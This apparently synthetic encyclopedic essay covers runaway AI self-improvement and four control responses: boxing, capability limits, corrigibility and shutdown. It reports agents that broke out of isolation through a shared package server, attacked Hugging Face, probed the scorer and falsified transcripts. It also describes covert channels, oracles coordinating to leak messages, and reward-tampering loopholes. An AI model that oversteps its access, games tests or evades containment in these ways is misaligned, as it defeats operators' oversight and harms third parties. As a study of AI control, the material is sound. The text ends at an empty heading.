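# Containment, capability limits, corrigibility and shutdown as responses to runaway AI self-improvement

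## Runaway self-improvement and the four responses to it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system produces a more capable version of itself or a more capable successor, which then does the same. If the rounds come fast enough, the process could compress years of AI progress into months or less, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Much of the concern is that people would not have time to check each new system. If they need several months to examine one system, they might have only weeks to examine the next, and by then that system might already be building another.

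There are four kinds of proposals for keeping control: confining the system (containment), restricting its abilities or resources (capability limitation), designing it to accept correction (corrigibility), and keeping the means to switch it off (shutdown). A system's operators are the people entitled to correct it or shut it down.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the idea of runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and people would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that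 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People often omit that proviso when they quote the passage, and it is demanding. The machine must know how people could control it, tell them truthfully, and remain willing to do so after it has designed something cleverer than itself.

Good also did not estimate how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each improvement would take, and whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on both. A machine that can design a better one might manage only a slightly better one, and might need longer each time.

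People long pictured runaway self-improvement as a single program that rewrites its own code and then runs the improved version. Researchers have built small-scale examples of this. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November preprint in which a freely downloadable model edited some of its own weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the wider field, similarly found that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that nobody has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

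AI companies now worry about a scenario in which a company runs many copies of a model as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer), and these agents write code, run experiments and oversee the training of the next model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a full working day. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

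The two pictures pose quite different control problems. A safeguard on a self-rewriting program has to survive edits to that program, while one on an AI workforce has to hold across a great many copies at once and then carry over to a successor whose weights did not exist when the operators installed the safeguard. However, a training run that lasts months gives people a natural point to pause and inspect the successor.

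### The feedback model

Better software lets the same chips supply more research labour, and more labour produces better software. Working against this, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues capture the contest with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice the progress because some of them duplicate each other's work. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases as software improves only if λ is larger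 than β.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Progress slows over time when r is below 1, continues at a constant rate when r is exactly 1, and speeds up for as long as r is above 1.

For example, suppose λ is 1, so that there is no penalty for parallel work, and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

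| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | about 26 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | almost 27 years |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement, so a modest difference in r determines whether there is an upheaval within about two years or a generation of slowing progress.

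Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and arrived at central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

There is some reason to doubt these figures. In two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which probably makes software research look more productive than it would be on a fixed stock of chips. The calculation also uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, caps λ at 1 in his account of the standard model because researchers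 working in parallel get in each other's way. Even with r unchanged at about 1.39, setting λ to 1 means the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate. For instance, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

### What could slow the loop

The equation already includes diminishing returns, as β, but not the other frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. There is less evidence on those frictions.

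Computing power is probably the most serious constraint, since researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to run AI workers. Nobody yet knows whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce runaway self-improvement. If small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, computing power is less of a constraint.

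Data limits progress more in some fields than in others. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, but in mathematics and coding a model can learn from its own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check much of AI research, while biology depends on slower and noisier feedback from the physical world. Training runs also take time, currently three months or more, though a company can keep improving one model after its initial training instead of starting over.

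Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, conclude that tasks that resist automation do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Their model also includes feedback through hardware and the wider economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks how fast automation must advance when only software is improving. He objects to the assumption that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can equal a brilliant one, so he splits r into efficiency returns and capability returns. Efficiency returns measure growth in the amount of research a chip supplies on tasks AI can already do. Capability returns measure how quickly the tasks that only people can do stop holding research back.

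In this model, an explosion requires the values for both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the work left to people becomes the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws from the uncertain inputs. He warns against reading that share as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws.

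Ord has a more mathematical doubt. If the top row of the table is continued, infinitely many doublings fit into about 29 months, so the curve has a vertical asymptote. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally. Ord argues that the asymptote comes from treating the feedback as continuous, when in reality it happens in steps. A system helps to build a successor, the company puts the successor to work, and the next round begins. He calls the length of a step the generation time. If generation time has any minimum, only finitely many steps fit before a given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote, however large the steps become.

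Self-improvement can go through infinitely many steps in a finite time only if the steps shrink quickly enough. Steps of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on would add up to one year. Steps of a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit.

Ord finds it more plausible that progress would go through phases. It would first speed up as AI takes over the research, then settle into a much faster but steady exponential once generation time stops falling, and finally level off. This is only partly reassuring, because even without a vertical asymptote, a tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

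### Where things stand

People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun partly because they use the term differently. In a July note, two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found people using it for any feedback from AI to AI research, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for a loop with no people in it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the last meaning and says "We are not there yet". More useful questions are how much of the research AI does and whether the resulting acceleration could sustain itself.

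AI already does a lot of the work of AI research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Without help, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for running models. Ideas still come mostly from people. The researchers responsible for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released alongside the figures, some of them described working out ideas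 in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

The best outside evidence on pace concerns Anthropic, where METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

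Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and rests largely on tasks with clear answers.

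Progress at twice the old pace is still some way from being self-sustaining. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in computing power or human labour, and people still direct the research at Anthropic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concluded from a rough calculation in September that the feedback was too weak for this, though apparently getting stronger. METR's November findings are newer but do not settle the matter, because a feedback loop with r below 1 can also produce a temporary burst of faster progress.

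Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its own safety policy, which is roughly two years of progress in one year with AI as the plausible cause. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The threshold measures how fast progress is now, not whether it will keep accelerating.

Some observers expect that AI self-improvement will not run away. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to building models but predicts progress closer to a straight line, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in the term refers to and points out that the redacted evidence came from a company about to go public. The two METR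 researchers reviewed the candidate bottlenecks in July and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that possibility is reason enough to work on the control problem now.

### Why a system might resist

Fast progress would be less worrying if every system along the way cooperated. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) give the classic reason to doubt that they would. Both argue that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, now known as instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help it achieve almost any other goal. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a more capable successor would not necessarily have better aims.

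A system whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible would have reason to stay on, keep its goal and gain computing power, even if it had no ill will and no fear of death. If its operators switch it off, it proves no more theorems. If they give it a different goal, it will prove fewer, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. More computing power would help it prove more, and a network connection could help it get that power.

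Now suppose the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operators did not intend. Its operators will want to confine it, correct it or turn it off as soon as they find out. It has a reason to prevent each of these responses and to keep its operators from finding out.

The argument describes an idealised agent that plans ahead and consistently pursues a stable goal. Omohundro himself presented the drives as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them, and a system whose only goal is to finish a short task has little reason to preserve itself beyond that task. A system that cannot be sure its successor will share its aims also has a reason not to build one, which works against the pressure towards self-improvement.

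The incidents of 2026 fit part of the theory. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cyber evaluations in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents acquired access and covered their tracks during an assigned task, as Omohundro and Bostrom's work would broadly predict, but this is not evidence that they cared about staying switched on.

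### The four responses

Containment restricts the routes by which a system can affect or communicate with the outside world, including its network connection and the people who read its output. Capability limitation restricts the system's abilities and resources, or the scope of its aims. Corrigibility shapes its preferences so that it accepts correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its operators. Shutdown stops the system from running.

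Real policies combine these responses. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider measures including testing on air-gapped networks (ones with no connection to other computers), limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular workloads in data centres. The responses also depend on one another. Shutdown depends partly on containment having worked, because an off switch is of little use against a system that has already copied itself to someone else's machines.

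One question applies to all four: what must be true of the system, of its operators and of its successors for this to work?

Each response depends on a different condition. Containment works only if the system cannot find a way out that its builders missed. Corrigibility could in principle work even on a system able to escape, provided its preferences are what its designers believe them to be. Capability limits require someone to know which abilities are dangerous before the system has them, and shutdown requires someone to notice trouble while the system can still be stopped.

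Operators may not use the controls they have. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, says there may be mechanisms for reversing course, but people might be unwilling to give up what cheap superintelligence offers them. The same temptation gives operators a reason to loosen containment that makes a system less useful, or to drop a capability limit that a competitor ignores.

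Successor systems are the hardest case for all four responses, because a safeguard built for one system does not automatically carry over to the next. Each new system needs its own containment, capability limits and shutdown mechanism, and AI systems will make up a growing share of the labour available to build them. Zittrain notes that each generation might also refine the definition of "better" that the next one has to meet, so after a few generations the systems could be quite unlike the one that people originally checked. Ord raises the worse possibility that a single misaligned system deliberately corrupts all its successors.

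## Boxing and air-gapping

Containment, also called boxing or confinement, began as a problem in ordinary computer security. When a customer on a shared computer runs a program that somebody else owns, the program could secretly send the customer's data to its owner. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run such a program so that it could pass information to nobody except the customer. The obvious leaks were files and messages, but a program could also hide a little information in its bill, since the owner gets a copy, or slow the machine down in a pattern that another program could detect. Lampson called paths of this last kind, which nobody had intended for communication, covert channels.

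Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. Instead, he proposed that any program a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. The trusted programs then have to guard against every possible leak, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Blocking the known channels could also take a lot of resources, so he suggested that customers who could tolerate some leakage might only limit how much information the covert channels could carry.

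The adversary in Lampson's problem was the program's owner, but when researchers applied the idea to advanced AI, it became the program itself, which might search for channels its builders never listed. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an oracle, a contained system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design is hard to control. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked how developers could safely test a system of roughly human ability before they know its aims or abilities.

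One example of the risk is a system trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number it can store. A capable system might find the same bugs. If the software running the game could record an even higher score, the system would have a reason to break out of the game, and then perhaps to look for other computers. Developers need tests to find out whether a system is dangerous, but testing a dangerous system may itself be unsafe.

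### The layers of a box

A good box has several layers, so that a system that breaks through one still faces another. The innermost is a sandbox, a software environment meant to keep a program away from the host computer's files, network connection and other programs. A virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, isolates the program more strongly. Babcock and colleagues noted that people were still finding security flaws in leading sandboxes and virtual machines.

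Running an AI system on separate hardware is meant to stop it from exchanging information with other programs on the same machine or reading what earlier ones left behind. The machine is also easier to restore to a clean state after a test, provided the system never had enough access to rewrite the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.

An air gap is meant to stop a system from copying itself elsewhere or getting help from outside. But an air-gapped computer still has physical effects on its surroundings, and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a confined system might manipulate its hardware to send information out. Physical shielding, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, is meant to stop such signals. When Babcock and colleagues wrote, shielding was mainly a military technology.

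Restrictions on staff are meant to stop people from undoing the other layers. A developer might connect an air-gapped machine to something else to get around a technical problem, and a persuasive system might talk someone into letting it out.

Even a perfect air gap does not protect the test results, since the system could still falsify its own logs. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted records that the system cannot alter, tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves, and separation between experiments that run at the same time. They classed containment measures as light, medium or heavy according to how much they burden developers. Light measures are about as burdensome as adopting a piece of software, while heavy ones severely hinder development or make the system much less useful. They thought light containment was enough for the AI research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for a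 system that had demonstrated self-improvement. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) points out that completely isolating a system may mean giving up its benefits.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of containment on real systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and use security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. However, they could all get software packages from a shared internal server that was connected to the internet.

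OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened next on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Roughly 1,200 agents coordinated, using the shared server as their message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part.

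The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code on one part of the company's systems, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also used an account at a company OpenAI does not name and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

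Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was at risk. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, nine days after they had first run code on Hugging Face's servers.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer did not check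 this, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

This is quite close to the Mario example, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded smaller versions of the same behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and was rewarded. The problem does not seem to be confined to one company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions.

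The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI responded, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI.

### What a box depends on

A box works only if its builders know every channel, because the system inside needs only one to get out. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but had not foreseen that agents could use the package server to reach both the internet and one another. This broke Lampson's 1973 rule, because the agents were calling a program that was neither confined nor trustworthy. Babcock and colleagues had also asked for separation between simultaneous experiments. The general danger was therefore familiar, but OpenAI missed this particular path.

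Builders also have to fix flaws faster than the system finds new ones. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down the package server after discovering that agents had taken it over. Over two days it removed the shared login details and blocked the flaws it knew about, and on 7 July it restarted the evaluations. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

OpenAI now plans to use several independent controls and to have AI agents continually test them. Independence is essential because three layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through one attempt in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if a single flaw opens all three. In July, flaws in one shared server compromised both the barrier between the agents and the internet and the barrier between individual agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that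 researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The box must also be in place before the system becomes dangerous. Babcock and colleagues warned that the first system with human-level general intelligence might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, and that its developers might run it without suitable safeguards. Something similar happened at OpenAI on a smaller scale. On 8 May, an agent had a training task that required it to complete a spreadsheet using online files it had no permitted way to open. It tried to break into the package server to get them and failed, but by 26 May other agents had reached the internet. These agents were in ordinary training runs, well before the July evaluations, and OpenAI had chosen its controls based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

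Finally, boxing only works if nobody lets the system out. Much of the older discussion of this condition concerns whether a system could persuade its guards to release it. At OpenAI, nobody decided to release the agents, but people kept using a box that had already leaked. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people responsible for detecting and responding to the July outage did not realise how significant this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

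OpenAI did not have an air gap, so none of this shows that one would have failed. The agents were also working without the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding those from Codex could reduce attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of their previous rate. This reduction comes from making the model less inclined to attack, so containment would then depend partly on the model's good behaviour.

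### Boxing a laboratory

An air gap is practical for a single machine running a single experiment. Self-improvement requires large computing clusters, training data, many experiments, and people or agents to act on the results. If a contained system is to do this research, the box has to surround most of a laboratory, including staff who leave each day and software that needs updates from outside. OpenAI's agents had access to the package server because they needed it for their work.

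A sandboxed system's work also has to leave the sandbox to be useful. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Once a company adopts such code, sandboxing the system that wrote it no longer contains the code's effects. Chan and colleagues also quote OpenAI as saying that it uses agents in "training, evaluating, and securing future models", so AI systems are already helping to build the containment for later models.

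A box also has to contain each of those successors. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the whole break-in. Lampson had required a confined program to keep no memory between runs, and Babcock and colleagues wanted developers to be able to restore the hardware completely after each test. Both precautions matter more when the next model in the box is more capable than the last.

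Training a model in a leaky box may also teach it to look for leaks. The research model behind most of the July attack had been in training while the earlier message board and unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the training runs behind that model went on, and that some of this probing earned rewards.

### Containment as a temporary measure

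Few researchers expect a box to hold a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites an apparent consensus that nobody can maintain confinement, and the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". Defenders of boxing reply that it can still be useful for a limited time. A box might hold a roughly human-level system while people test it or use it for safety research, and what they learn could help them make the next system safe.

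In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) compares boxing an AI to running a nuclear power plant. Engineers keep a reactor's chain reaction at a level where no nuclear explosion occurs, rather than building the reactor to contain one. Similarly, he thinks a box should mainly prevent unlimited self-improvement, because more than 50 independent safety measures might together contain a human-level system but probably not a superintelligence.

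He also argues that operators should use the system as little as possible. If each question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to disaster, operators who ask 1,000 questions and then stop have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of avoiding one. They could use those questions to reduce their need for the system, for example by asking it once for the code of a narrower program that searches for drugs.

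This calculation depends on people stopping. The chance of avoiding disaster falls to 37% after 10,000 questions and to nearly zero after 100,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one group of experiments, and an automated research workforce would be much larger. The calculation also assumes every question is equally risky, which would not be true of a system that becomes more capable as it works. Turchin acknowledges that a box is only a local solution, because other developers might not use one.

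The July incident lends some support to the defenders' view. A box that leaks can still be useful if it gives warning, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluations then and not resumed them, it might have prevented the attack.

But a temporary box is much less useful if the system behaves well until people release it. Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system turns against its owners. Babcock and colleagues expected that a system that knows it is in a test will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is meant to detect. If a misaligned system would pass as reliably as a safe one, testers can't use the result to tell them apart.

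Turchin hopes to catch the system when it first considers deception. The system cannot hide its thoughts until it thinks of hiding them, so there must be a moment, perhaps only a millisecond long, when an observer could see the plan. This works only if the observer can read the system's thoughts, but the internal processes of most neural networks are opaque.

Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, and the agents' reasoning in July was often candid. One agent called using a leaked login to attack Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", and others wrote about deceiving the scorer. OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer it offers with Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the agent runs it tested. Better monitoring could make a temporary box considerably more useful for systems like these.

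The same agents also tried to make cheating look like honest work. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that there was little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. If a more capable system did try to deceive its human reviewers, its good behaviour in the box would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside.

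## Getting useful answers out of a contained system

Even a box with no technical flaws has one deliberate opening, because people want something from the system inside. In his 2010 discussion of an intelligence explosion, Chalmers remarked that a leakproof system is impossible or pointless. He considered creating the first advanced systems in a simulated world with no route into ours, where several generations could improve on one another while people watched and decided whether any was safe to release. A system that people can't observe is useless to them, but watching it is already a leak, because what they see could lead them to open the box.

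Chalmers also wanted to keep information about people away from the system. He thought a sufficiently advanced system with access to human writing could model human psychology well enough to get itself released, even without talking to anyone. Today's language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they fail this condition before anyone tries to contain them.

Most proposals for containing question-answering systems, or oracles, would limit either how much information an answer can convey or what the system can gain from giving it.

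### Short answers and fixed menus

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle wants to escape and at least one possible answer would eventually get it released. Their low-bandwidth oracle cannot give that answer. Its operators either restrict it to a list of answers they believe are harmless, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no", or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

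The list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle gets a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0 if it comes last, and something in between otherwise. It must maximize only the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers.

A system limited to twenty yes-or-no answers cannot make a persuasive speech, but its answers can form 2^20, or 1,048,576, different sequences. If the operators would act differently on each sequence, the system could steer them towards any of about a million outcomes. Restricting how much the system can say therefore reduces its influence but does not remove it, and *Superintelligence cannot be contained* cites Bostrom's view that even minimal communication channels cannot fully guarantee safety. The question matters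 as much as the length of the answer, because even a single "yes" is dangerous if the operators have asked whether they can safely release the system.

Running several oracles creates another problem, because they may coordinate. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit if it gets them released. OpenAI's agents coordinated in July 2026 even though the company meant to isolate them, so operators can't assume that oracles won't. If 10,000 copies of a system each gave one yes-or-no answer a day and coordinated, they could send about 200 words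 of text a day.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking a contained AI, or oracle, questions that break into small parts, so that people can check each part before going on to the next. A mathematical proof is a good example because a computer can check every line. Advice about which research project to fund is harder to check. For this, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project from the same list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out, although this rewards only the kinds of success that the judges can recognise.

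### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Even short answers can be self-fulfilling. If an oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the shares and push the price up. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it has no incentive to give self-fulfilling ones.

After the oracle answers, it usually shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs: people never see the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. The reward is

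R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which gives the highest average score when the oracle reports its true expectation. The oracle does best by predicting what F would be if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing by persuading readers to release it, because it earns nothing whenever there are readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing causes: the state of the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

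Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company was on course for a profit of 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, but publishing that figure raised the profit to 7.8. The error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

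An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would predict 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be accurate, but only because publishing it changed the outcome. The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy to avoid the influence, and sometimes its answer is more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so the operators never have to hide a real answer.

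The original design works only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scorer and the scorer has a real outcome to measure. For example, if people ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment when an erasure occurs. The operators also must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback only from erasures, which might happen only once in every hundred questions.

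### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a setup in which the operator who reads the agent's answers sits with the computer in a sealed room with one door. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

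The agent tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode. That reward is final before the operator can do anything outside, so power over the outside world would be useless to the agent. If this design works, it is an exception to the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power.

The loophole is that the computer stores the reward in its memory. The agent might come to believe that the stored number is its real reward, and trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the number. Cohen and colleagues try to close the loophole by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict an episode. They assume that a model needs more memory if it tracks how the agent's actions affect the outside world and then its reward, whereas a model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can use less.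 Under this assumption, they prove that a large enough memory penalty can make the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models as high as desired. Their experimental evidence is modest. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory.

The proof also requires that no information passes into or out of the closed room and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The agent must include the true model of the world among those it considers, which makes it far too demanding to run. The guarantee covers only the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer informal arguments for the period before that. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, cautions that adding these features to a practical system would need separate analysis and justification.

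Even if the agent has no ambitions outside the room, its answers may be wrong. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so its answers only need to seem correct to the operator. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error. After discovering a bad answer, a team could ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal and gradually become better judges. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously, since the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator rewards it. But the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

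### Persuading the gatekeeper

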